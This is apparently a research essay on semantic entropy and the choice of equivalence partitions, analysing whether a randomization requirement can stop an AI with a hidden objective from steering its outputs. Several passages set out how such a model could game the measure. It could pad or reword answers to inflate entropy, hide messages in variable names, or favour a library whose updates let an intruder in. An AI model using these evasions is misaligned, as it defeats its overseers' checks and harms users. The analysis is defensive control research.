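The method starts by giving the model the same request M times, typically ten, and collecting the answers. Because the request doesn't change, the answers reflect the distribution that a randomization requirement must apply to.

A classifier then compares the answers in pairs. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. Each answer is read together with the question, because an answer such as "Paris" makes no claim on its own. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. The classifier, a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model DeBERTa-large, labels each ordered pair "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and two answers match only if the label is "entailment" in both directions.

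Matching answers go into one group. The probability of a meaning c, given the request x, is the total probability of the texts that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every text s in c.

Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of these totals:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log₂ P(c | x), summed over every meaning c.

Nobody can list every possible text, so in practice both sums run over the sample. The follow-up study in *Nature* by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gives two ways to estimate the probability of a group Cᵢ. The first uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled texts, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1:

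P(Cᵢ) ≈ (total probability of the sampled texts in Cᵢ) / (total probability of all sampled texts).

The second, called discrete semantic entropy, only counts. If mᵢ of the M answers fall into group Cᵢ, then

P(Cᵢ) ≈ mᵢ / M.

Counting works even when a provider does not disclose its model's probabilities. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments.

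### A worked example

Suppose a user asks which library to use for extracting dates, and the overseer samples ten answers.

| Answer | Times sampled | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Use library D." | 3 | 0.24 |
| "Library D." | 2 | 0.20 |
| "I would use library D." | 1 | 0.12 |
| "You should use library D." | 1 | 0.08 |
| "Use library A." | 2 | 0.10 |
| "I would use library A." | 1 | 0.06 |

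If every wording counts as a separate outcome, the sampled frequencies have an entropy of 2.45 bits. A correct grouping leaves two meanings, D with seven answers and A with three, and the discrete semantic entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits.

The other 1.57 bits are wording entropy.

The version that uses probabilities counts each distinct text's probability once. The D texts add up to 0.64 and the A texts to 0.16. Dividing both by their total of 0.80 gives 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The two estimates differ because ten draws are a small sample. Neither includes the remaining 20 per cent of probability, which belongs to texts that were not drawn. Some of those may recommend B or C.

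Kuhn and colleagues had used a different estimator in 2023. It averages −log₂ P(Cᵢ | x) over the k groups found:

SE ≈ −(1/k) Σ log₂ P(Cᵢ | x).

They describe this average as unbiased, but it gives every group the same weight, however rarely the model produces it. In the example it comes to 1.64 bits, although two outcomes can have at most 1 bit of entropy. The model that uses D 97 per cent of the time has a true entropy of 0.24 bits, but the formula gives about 5 bits once all four libraries have appeared in the sample. The 2024 estimators avoid this error because they weight each group by its probability.

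The 2024 version still has a subtler distortion. Long texts have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Farquhar and colleagues replace the log-probability of a text with its average per token. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. Suppose a model recommends D in one fixed ten-token sentence 99 per cent of the time and A in another the remaining 1 per cent. Averaging per token turns 0.99 into 0.999 and 0.01 into 0.63. If both sentences appear in the sample and each counts once, the rescaled probabilities are 61 and 39 per cent, and the estimate is 0.96 bits instead of 0.08. An overseer who wants to enforce a number of bits would do better with plain probabilities or counts. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also argues that small perturbations of the model can shift sequence probabilities greatly, which makes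 an entropy computed from them unreliable.

### Greedy grouping and the order of the samples

Testing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, each in two directions. Kuhn and colleagues use a greedy shortcut that assigns each answer to a group in turn and never revises the assignment. The first answer starts a group. The procedure compares each later answer only with the first member of each existing group. The answer joins a group if it finds a match and starts a new one if it doesn't. Ten answers with the same meaning need only nine comparisons.

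The shortcut is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but a classifier's outputs may not be. For example, X, Y and Z might be a short, a medium and a long sentence that all recommend D. The classifier could match X with Y and Y with Z but fail to match X with Z.

- If Y comes first, X and Z both join it. There is one group and the entropy is 0.
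- If X or Z comes first, Y joins it but the remaining answer starts a group of its own. The entropy is 0.92 bits.

The same three answers therefore score 0 or 0.92 depending on their order. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that order can matter but report that the equivalences they inspected were usually clear.

Later work often removes the dependence on order. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), GPT-4.1 judges whether each pair of answers matches, and any answers linked by a chain of matches form one group. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) also groups answers by chains, because a language model's similarity judgements may be intransitive. Under either method, X, Y and Z would form one group regardless of order.

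Chains make a different mistake more likely, which is merging answers that differ in meaning. Suppose a classifier misses 7 per cent of true matches at random. With ten paraphrases of one answer, the greedy procedure keeps them all together only if nine comparisons in a row succeed, which happens 52 per cent of the time. With chains, an answer separates from the rest only if all nine of its links fail, which almost never happens. Now suppose five answers recommend D and five recommend A, and the classifier wrongly matches 1 per cent of such pairs. One false match among the 25 pairs is enough for chains to merge the two groups, and this happens in 22 per cent of samples.

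Several methods try to limit these mergers. *HEDGE* (2025), which covers questions about images, follows chains but adds a filter to keep contradictory answers apart. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) lets a claim join a group if it matches any member, then clusters a second time to break up the larger groups. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which works from the whole pattern of pairwise judgements, to remove errors in individual judgements.

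All these remedies work best when errors are scattered. If a classifier consistently fails to match short answers with long ones and the sample has no medium-length answers, no chain of matches can connect the short answers to the long ones.

### How well the measure flags wrong answers

Researchers usually test semantic entropy by checking whether it is higher for questions that a model gets wrong. The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

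Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions from each of two collections. TriviaQA questions cover general knowledge, and CoQA questions are about a passage given to the model. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, against 0.80 for token entropy adjusted for length. The figures on CoQA were 0.77 and 0.75. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model answered incorrectly and 1.89 when it answered correctly. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

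The *Nature* study narrowed its focus to confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary because another random draw could produce a different one. Farquhar and colleagues combined five collections of questions with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. Asking a model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states gave 0.687. Discrete semantic entropy did about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

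Two paragraphs can agree on some claims and differ on others, so the method needs adapting for longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. Each claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This score identified wrong claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether they were likely to be true.

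Later evaluations have been less favorable. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested six models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about images. With a standard entailment classifier, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.610. On WebQuestions, it was 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. The models, questions and classifier all differ from those in the *Nature* study, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

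Hoche and colleagues blame the comparison of answers more than the entropy calculation. They tested the standard comparison tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs, with similarity scored from 0 to 1. Entailment classifiers gave an average of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. A bare name paired with a full sentence giving the same name scored 0.27. Sentence encoders turn texts into lists of numbers, placing texts on similar subjects close together. They made the opposite mistake, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer copied the other but changed the key fact.

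To fix this, Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question and an answer together. The training examples came from Llama-3.1-8B, and a second model labelled each answer right or wrong. Training moved the encodings of two right answers to the same question closer together and those of right and wrong answers further apart. When this encoder decided which answers matched, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The comparisons took 0.03 seconds per question instead of 1.18, excluding the time to generate the 20 answers. This speed would matter in training, where the comparisons for 100,000 requests would take about 50 minutes instead of 33 hours.

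Even with perfect grouping, a small sample tends to miss rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025) compared estimates from ten answers with a benchmark computed from 100, and found that discrete semantic entropy is usually too low. They corrected it with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed from the number seen only once. The corrected estimator was the most accurate for each of the five models on all four collections of questions. Some questions in one collection, POTATO, have hundreds of correct answers with different meanings, which makes it unusually close to the situation of an overseer with many acceptable answers. For Phi-3.5, a small model, the correction reduced the mean squared error on POTATO from 1.91 to 0.73.

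### Degrees of similarity

Yes-or-no grouping treats all distinct meanings as equally far apart. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as "apple" from "house". Their method gives each pair of answers a degree of similarity and does not need groups.

In the version that performed best, the entailment classifier compares each pair in both directions. Each direction earns 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the sum of the two is the weight Wᵢⱼ of the link between answers i and j. These weights form a matrix W. Let T be the diagonal matrix that holds the total link weight of each answer, and let L = T − W. The heat kernel

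K = e^(−tL)

describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others along the links in time t. Answers joined by strong links, directly or through others, end up similar. After scaling, so that the diagonal entries of K add up to 1, its eigenvalues λᵢ also add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. Kernel language entropy is the von Neumann entropy of the scaled matrix,

−Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ.

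With only two answers, one eigenvalue is 1/(1 + e^(−2tW)) and the other is 1 minus that, where W is now the weight of the link between the answers. At t = 1, two contradictory answers have an entropy of 1 bit. If the classifier outputs "neutral" in both directions, W is 1 and the entropy is 0.53 bits. If each answer entails the other, W is 2 and the entropy is 0.13 bits, whereas ordinary semantic entropy would be 0. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any grouping, some choice of kernel reproduces ordinary semantic entropy, so their measure is more general.

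They tested it on 60 combinations of model and question set, and it beat semantic entropy in most of them. With LLaMA 2 70B, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions. With Falcon 40B on questions from Google searches, however, it fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. The method needs about as many entailment tests as semantic entropy, and the matrix arithmetic adds little computation. Hoche and colleagues also found the method more accurate than ordinary semantic entropy, at 0.677 against 0.610 with the standard classifier and 0.756 against 0.726 with their trained encoder.

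Graded similarity may not be an advantage for a randomization requirement. Libraries A and D might differ only in how they install updates, but the hidden objective could depend entirely on that difference. "Use library A" does not strictly contradict "Use library D", since a program could load both. If the classifier outputs "neutral", the measured entropy of a model that splits its choices evenly between them is about half a bit instead of one bit.

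The score also depends on t. As t approaches 0, no heat spreads and every answer counts as distinct, so ten paraphrases of one recommendation have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Nikitin and colleagues note that the entropy quickly falls to zero for large t. They can choose t by looking for values that separate right answers from wrong ones, or by avoiding values at which the measure collapses. Neither approach determines how many bits a free choice among four libraries should get.

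### When high entropy becomes the goal

Semantic entropy was developed as a warning signal, but a randomization requirement would make it a target, and the same errors would then have different consequences.

| | Flagging unreliable answers | Enforcing randomization |
|---|---|---|
| High score | A warning | A pass |
| One choice split into several groups | A needless warning | A fixed choice can pass |
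| Several choices merged into one group | A missed warning | A varied choice can fail |
| The model's incentive | None to raise the score | To raise it without giving up the choice it favours |

Some researchers already want models to vary their meaning more, though in settings where the model has no reason to deceive whoever is measuring it. *Intent Factored Generation* uses a form of semantic entropy to measure the diversity of a model's output and treats a high score as good. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes training models to vary their meaning more so that semantic entropy can help detect hallucinations. It notes that models trained to follow instructions may vary their meaning very little even when they are uncertain. Many ordinary models might therefore fail to meet a minimum semantic entropy even if they have no hidden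 objective.

Kuhn and colleagues, who invented the method with Farquhar and colleagues, state that semantic entropy does not protect against deception, and the latter group says it does not protect against models that systematically mislead their users. A model that always picks D for a hidden reason has a semantic entropy of zero, which would indicate no problem if the measure were used as a warning signal. Under a randomization requirement, the same zero would count as a failure, so the requirement would detect this model unless it could raise its semantic entropy in some other way.

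An AUROC doesn't help much in judging whether semantic entropy can be used in a randomization requirement. It measures only how well a score ranks questions, so it would stay the same if every score rose by one bit, but a floor of one bit would then be useless because every score would meet it. An AUROC also rewards scores for separating right answers from wrong ones, whereas a requirement applies to answers that are all acceptable. *HEDGE* even chooses its similarity threshold to maximize the AUROC, which an overseer couldn't do with a thousand working programs because none of them is wrong.

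Direct checks of the grouping are more relevant. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of their collections and found that the classifier was right about 93 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 95 per cent on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, only 61 per cent of the 100 classifications they checked were correct. This is worrying because a requirement to be random pushes models towards more varied output. However, many answers at that temperature were nonsense assembled from words in the passage, which an overseer's check for acceptable answers would reject.

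### Paraphrases in separate groups

Let G be the group that the classifier assigns to an answer, and suppose that it never puts two libraries into one group but sometimes splits answers about the same library. The identity for surface entropy then applies to groups:

H(G) = H(C) + H(G | C).

The last term is the wording entropy that remains after grouping. If the classifier splits recommendations of D into m groups by style, a model that always recommends D can reach log₂ m bits by using the styles equally often.

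This is far below the 60 bits that variable names could supply, but the floor is lower too. Four styles used equally often give the same semantic entropy as an even choice among four libraries. Semantic entropy reduces the possible false variation from billions of strings to a few groups, which is still enough for a model to meet the floor.

The diagnostic tests by Hoche and colleagues suggest where to find such styles. A model could recommend D in two words half the time and in a long sentence the other half. If the classifier fails to match the two, the score is 1 bit. Avoiding medium-length answers would also prevent chains of matching answers from joining the two groups. As with variable names, the model need not plan this, because training that rewards measured entropy would reinforce any wording that the classifier happens to split.

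The method can separate answers that agree even when the classifier makes no mistake. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain. A model could exploit this by adding a different true remark about D to each recommendation. No two answers would then entail each other, and ten answers would score 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would match the two BSkyB dates, but it might still separate two answers with unrelated remarks about D.

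Corrections for small samples can make false splits worse. Suppose a model recommends D ten times and the classifier wrongly puts three of the answers in groups of their own, leaving groups of seven, one, one and one. The plain count gives 1.36 bits. The Chao–Shen estimator, the ecological formula that McCabe and colleagues adapted, treats groups seen only once as a sign that more remain unseen, and gives 2.07 bits. That is more than the 2 bits of an even choice among four libraries, even though the model recommended D every time. McCabe and colleagues warn that false splits can bias the final estimate upwards, and they kept the grouping fixed in their tests. Without the correction, ten samples usually understate entropy. That is the safer error for an overseer, but it may cause a model that does choose evenly to fail.

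Smaller conventions can also create loopholes. In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of GPT-4's answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". This is sensible when high entropy is a warning, but in a randomization requirement it would give the maximum score for randomness to a model that declined to answer.

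### Distinct choices in one group

Merging errors are less dangerous in that they can't make a model's choices look more varied than they are. If the classifier sometimes merges different choices but never splits one, the entropy over groups can't exceed the entropy over choices. So if the entropy over groups meets the floor, the entropy over choices does too.

When the classifier merges different libraries into one group, a model that chooses evenly among the libraries can fail the requirement, and the requirement doesn't constrain how a model chooses within the group. Suppose the classifier merges A with D and B with C. The maximum score is then 1 bit, which a model can reach by using D half the time and B the other half. That model uses D twice as often as a model that chooses evenly among all four libraries, but both get the same score.

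Sentence encoders seem especially prone to this error. Answers that differ only in the name of a library resemble the pairs that scored 0.91 in the tests by Hoche and colleagues, so almost any matching threshold would group them together. If the same encoder also separated short answers from long ones, the floor would reward variation in length but not in the choice of library.

The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained corrects this for factual questions, but their training method doesn't work for free choices. It assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is reasonable for the capital of France. If libraries A, B, C and D are all acceptable, an encoder trained this way would learn to treat them as equivalent because each is correct, even though the model is supposed to choose among them at random. An overseer would need training pairs labelled by choice,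 and someone would have to specify the possible choices in advance.

Whole programs and research plans add another difficulty because they contain many choices. Nikitin and colleagues say that code generation needs its own careful evaluation. As in the biography test, an overseer could ask specific questions about each program, such as which library it loads and where it sends its error reports, then measure the entropy of the answers to each question separately. But writing the questions was the main source of errors in the biography test, and GPT-4 sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. A model that serves its objective through a default setting would pass if no question covered that setting.

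## When two acceptable answers count as the same choice

Writing questions about a program and training a classifier both require first deciding which differences between answers matter. Two programs that differ only in a default setting could count as one choice or two, and their text doesn't determine which. An overseer therefore needs to define what counts as the same choice before asking how accurately any tool applies that definition.

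To measure entropy over choices, the overseer needs that definition to be an equivalence relation, which has three properties.

- *Reflexive.* Every output is the same as itself.
- *Symmetric.* If X is the same as Y, then Y is the same as X.
- *Transitive.* If X is the same as Y and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z.

A relation with all three properties partitions outputs into equivalence classes, so each output belongs to exactly one class. The class probabilities therefore add up to 1.

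### From "always" to "never"

Similarity is usually reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. Suppose a coding assistant could tell users to check the digital signatures of software updates always, nearly always, usually, often, sometimes, rarely or never. Neighbouring answers in this list give much the same advice. But if neighbours count as the same choice, then by transitivity "always" and "never" do too.

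Clustering methods give different results for such chains, as they did for the short, medium and long recommendations of D. If all seven versions are equally likely and a classifier matches only neighbours, greedy grouping in the order above gives an entropy of 1.95 bits. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that process images and text, groups all answers linked by a chain of matches, so it would give 0 bits.

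We can solve this by picking a property f that every output has and counting X and Y as the same when f(X) = f(Y). This relation is transitive because equality is. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs in a longer chain with smaller steps. For the seven versions, f could be whether the advice is to check at least half the time. The boundary then separates two versions that are nearly alike, perhaps "often" and "sometimes", and somebody has to justify putting it there. Every equivalence relation has this form, since f(X) can be the class that X belongs to. Choosing a definition of sameness therefore means choosing which property of an answer matters.

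Asking people which answers are the same doesn't guarantee a partition either. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that some judgements of sameness are subjective, such as whether ordering in Indian food is the same as going out for Thai food. It explicitly requires the group's verdict to be symmetric and transitive. These constraints are needed because majority judgements can be intransitive even when every voter is consistent. Suppose one annotator puts X, Y and Z together, a second separates only Z and a third separates only X. Two match X with Y, and two match Y with Z, but only one matches X with Z.

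### Five definitions and five pairs

An overseer could define sameness in at least five ways.

- *Mutual entailment.* Two texts are the same if each must be true whenever the other is.
- *Same behaviour.* Two programs are the same if they return the same output for every input.
- *Same value to the user.* Two answers are the same if somebody who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other.
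- *Same strategy.* Two solutions are the same if they solve the problem in the same way.
- *Same consequences.* Two outputs are the same if they have the same effects on everything the overseer cares about.

The table shows how these definitions would treat five pairs of outputs if somebody applied them without error.

| Pair | Mutual entailment | Same behaviour | Same value to the user | Same strategy | Same consequences |
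|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program with two sets of variable names | No verdict | Same | Same | Same | Same, unless the names carry a message |
| Two programs that pass the same tests, one with a latent flaw | No verdict | Different, if the flaw ever changes an output | Depends on whether the user would learn of the flaw | Usually the same | Different |
| Two programs built on libraries A and D | No verdict | Same | Usually the same | Usually the same | Different, if D's updates let an intruder in |
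| Two research plans, one with a step left out | Different | No verdict | Depends on which plan the user sees first | Usually the same | Different, if the step matters |
| One recommendation with two rationales | Different | Same, if only the recommendation counts as output | Disputed | Different | Usually the same |

Only the last definition matches the harm in every row, but nobody can apply it directly, because the overseer would have to foresee the consequences of each output. The other definitions are substitutes that are easier to check.

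### Programs that behave alike

A program isn't true or false, so entailment doesn't strictly apply to it. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tried entailment classifiers on code, but the classifiers put most functionally different programs into a single cluster. A model that varied its programs widely would therefore get an entropy score close to zero. Bouchard and colleagues replaced the classifier with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether two programs would return the same outputs for all valid inputs. They checked these judgements by running code and report that 93 to 97 per cent of the "equivalent" verdicts were correct.

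Behaviour does at least have an exact definition. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) treats a program y as a function f_y and counts y and y′ as equivalent if

f_y(i) = f_y′(i) for every input i.

Renaming variables does not affect this relation. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the relation holds, so the method runs each program on a fixed set of test inputs and groups programs whose outputs all match. Two programs that differ only in a latent flaw therefore fall into the same class unless a test input triggers the flaw.

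Such misses are common. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined fixes that AI systems had written for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. Using a specialized tool to search for differences, it found that an average of 29.6 per cent of the fixes that passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' own fix. Tests from two existing generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, revealed no differences. Whether two fixes count as the same choice can therefore depend on the tool used to compare them.

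*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) also searches for differences. A language model reads two programs, writes inputs that might make them diverge, sees the results and tries again. One diverging input proves that the programs differ, but failing to find one does not prove that they are equivalent. The search found that 24 per cent of the programs that had passed a benchmark's unit tests differed from the reference solution, or 18.7 per cent after correcting for errors in the procedure. Allamanis and Yin had prompted for varied solutions, including incorrect ones, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

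Some differences between answers don't matter. If a task asks for positions in a list but doesn't specify their order, [3, 4] and [4, 3] are equally good. Allamanis and Yin use a second model to discard such cases, but they point out that which cases can be discarded depends on the purpose. Two of their programs for counting a word's occurrences disagreed on a string of Greek letters, because a capital sigma has two lower-case forms. That disagreement may be irrelevant in a student exercise but important in software for international use.

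They also treat decimal numbers as equal if they are close enough, count all error messages as equivalent, and ignore memory use. These conventions are sensible for checking whether code is correct, but each merges outputs that could differ in how well they serve a hidden objective. For example, a program could hide a message in the last digits of its results.

The four libraries illustrate a more basic problem with this definition. Programs built on A and D can return the same dates for every document, so the definition treats them as identical even if D's update mechanism lets an intruder into the machine. All four libraries then belong to one class, the maximum entropy is zero, and a model that always picks D reaches that maximum. The overseer could extend "output" to cover network connections and installed packages, but would first have to realize that updates might matter.

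### Plans that leave something out

Suppose one research plan has ten steps, and a shorter one is the same except that it leaves out a check for contaminated test data. The longer plan entails the shorter one but not the reverse, so they count as different choices under mutual entailment. They would also count as different if the missing step were a reminder to label the charts.

In long texts, almost any two answers differ in some detail. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) applied mutual entailment to multi-sentence answers about what to do in a simulated crisis. Most pairs were neutral in both directions, and the inconsistency scores were too high to distinguish one model or experiment from another. A model could exploit this by varying the details of its answers, just as it could by adding a different remark to each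 recommendation of D.

The judge in *VISTA* uses a looser rule. Its instructions are to ignore the level of detail and check only whether one answer's core claim covers the other's. This keeps padding from counting as variety, but it also tends to miss harmful omissions. The judge would probably merge the nine-step plan with the ten-step plan, for example, because the missing check looks like a matter of detail.

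*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how varied a model's answers are, counts two outputs as different if and only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Taken literally, this definition doesn't make sameness symmetric, because somebody who has read the nine-step research plan would benefit from the full one, but somebody who has read the full plan would gain nothing from the shorter one. The overseer could count two plans as different if a reader of either would benefit from the other. Sameness would then be symmetric but still not transitive, since a series of additions that are each too small to benefit anyone can add up to one that does.

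### One shop, two reasons

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give answers that are both good and varied. In their example, a user wants to buy a leather wallet and asks for one shop to try, without the reasoning. The original model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with reasons. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because their rationales differ.

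Counting shops gives 1.5 bits, and counting each rationale separately gives 2 bits, the maximum for four samples. The second count is defensible for someone who wants lively and informative text. But it doesn't suit someone worried that a model steers customers to one shop, because the model could recommend Bellroy every time and still get the maximum score by inventing new reasons.

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It treats two answers to a multiple-choice question as equivalent if they select the same option, and two answers to a maths problem as equivalent if their final results are equivalent, even if the reasoning differs. By the same principle, the two Bellroy answers would count as the same choice.

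*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight categories and defines a meaningful difference between responses for each. For "Name one Spanish-speaking country", the difference is a different correct answer, and for a riddle it is different creative elements. For maths, it is a different solution strategy, because the final answer should always be the same. One example is the question of how many divisors 196 has. Two solutions that both reach nine use different strategies if one lists the divisors and the other factorizes 196 as 2² × 7² and calculates (2 + 1)(2 + 1) = 9.

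Both conventions suit their purposes, and so does the looser one in *Calibrated?* (2026), which measures the uncertainty of medical answers. Its clustering prompt groups answers that share a diagnosis or treatment, and two drugs of the same class can count as the same treatment. The paper calls the clustering of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined" and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That is fair for testing whether a model is unsure of its diagnosis. Under a randomization requirement, however, a model that secretly favoured one manufacturer could choose evenly among drug classes and still pick that manufacturer's product within each class.

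### What human annotators agree on

To turn their definition into a classifier, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs themselves, then trained a version of DeBERTa on 1,000 pairs and tested it on the other 100. The main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79 per cent, but an appendix gives 71.0 per cent. Even at the higher figure, it got about one pair in five wrong. The classifier compares each new output with a randomly chosen member of each existing class, so its errors can produce different classes from one run to the next.

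The guidelines told annotators to focus on whether two outputs would give a user distinct value. Under this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. Ignoring names is usually right, but it would hide the preference of a model that named every villain after the same politician. The annotations also provide little evidence about choices in programming, because Zhang and colleagues excluded requests for code when they selected prompts from real conversations.

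To compare several measures with human judgement, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Half the annotators used their own sense of what was meaningful, and half received the definition for the relevant category. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Among people who judged for themselves, agreement was 90 per cent overall but 74 per cent for creative writing.

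The *NoveltyBench* classifier's correlation with the majority verdict was 0.60 overall. On questions with many correct answers, which most resemble the choice among four libraries, it was 0.13. That figure comes from 15 pairs, but three language models given the category's definition matched the majority on all 15. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from not specifying which difference matters, at least on simple questions.

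Agreement among readers is still limited evidence for an overseer. Jain and colleagues left maths problems out of the human study because the annotators lacked the skill to judge them, so nobody checked the "same strategy" criterion on those problems. More importantly, readers can only judge differences they notice, and most would agree that a program with a well-hidden flaw is the same as one without it.

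### Coarse and fine partitions

For a single request, let S be the score that the hidden objective gives to each output. The model's average score is

E[S] = Σ P(c) E[S | c], summed over every class c,

where P(c) is the probability of class c and E[S | c] is the average score of the outputs that the model produces within it. A rule that applies to classes can at most fix P(c). The model can still choose outputs within each class, so it can move its average score over a range of

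Σ P(c) × (highest S in c − lowest S in c), summed over every class c.

The argument against relying on a fixed partition has four premises.

1. Randomizing over classes removes the model's influence on S only if this range is zero, which requires S to be constant within every class that the model uses.
2. The overseer does not know S. An overseer who did could penalize high scores directly and would have no need for randomness.
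3. If a class contains two different outputs, some possible S gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Only a partition that puts every string in its own class is therefore safe against every possible S.
4. Under that partition, entropy over classes is surface entropy, and a model can meet most floors on surface entropy by varying its wording.

If all four hold, a coarse partition leaves the model free to choose within classes, while a fine one rewards wording again.

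Suppose a program uses one of four libraries, updates either automatically or manually, and has 20 variables with 8 suitable names each. The program serves the model's hidden objective only if it uses library D with automatic updates, which happens in one program in eight when all options are equally likely. The table shows the highest rate at which a model could serve its objective under each partition. The last column assumes that entropy must be at least 95 per cent of its maximum and that the model meets this floor by spreading its remaining probability evenly.

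| Outputs count as the same if they share | Number of classes | Highest rate if classes are exactly even | Highest rate under a 95% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond passing the tests | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| The library | 4 | 25% | 42% |
| The library and update setting | 8 | 12.5% | 30% |
| The library, update setting and one variable name | 64 | 12.5% | 38% |
| The whole text | 2⁶³ | 12.5% | 100% |

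If all acceptable answers count as one class, the model has nothing to randomize. If each library is a class, the model has to use each library equally often but can turn on automatic updates whenever it uses library D, which doubles the rate of harm. Defining classes by both library and update setting gives the best result. If the classes also distinguish names, each extra name weakens a percentage floor. When every text is its own class, the names supply 60 of a possible 63 bits and a 95% floor requires only 59.85, so the model can meet the floor by varying the names alone.

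The fourth premise depends on the floor being below the maximum. If the model chose every text with equal probability, the rate would be 12.5 per cent, as the table shows. But a real model will not choose that evenly, and the figure also assumes that every library has the same number of wordings.

The third premise allows S to be any function, including one that favours an arbitrary list of strings that no model could remember. UK AISI asks for randomness only over all the adversarial side-objectives that the model "can access". This excludes many functions, but not all those that depend on wording, because a rule such as "call the first variable d" is easy to follow. We can't tell from simplicity alone whether a hidden objective would ever depend on a variable's name, because that is a question about likely harms.

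Names can matter if the aim is to send a hidden message, because any difference that a receiver can see can carry information. The 20 names can carry 60 bits per program, compared with 3 bits for the library and update setting. A partition that merges different names cannot close this channel. The overseer could instead run every program through software that replaces the names with standard ones, but this works only because changing the names doesn't alter what the program does.

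### Can meaning itself settle the partition?

Two classic philosophy papers give an overseer reasons to doubt that language already determines which outputs mean the same thing. In *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949), Nelson Goodman argued that no two different words have exactly the same meaning. For any two terms P and Q, the phrase "a P that is not a Q" describes a P but does not describe a Q, so some context always separates them. He suggested speaking of degrees of likeness instead. His argument parallels the third premise above, and his suggestion leads back to the chain from "always" to "never", since likeness isn't transitive.

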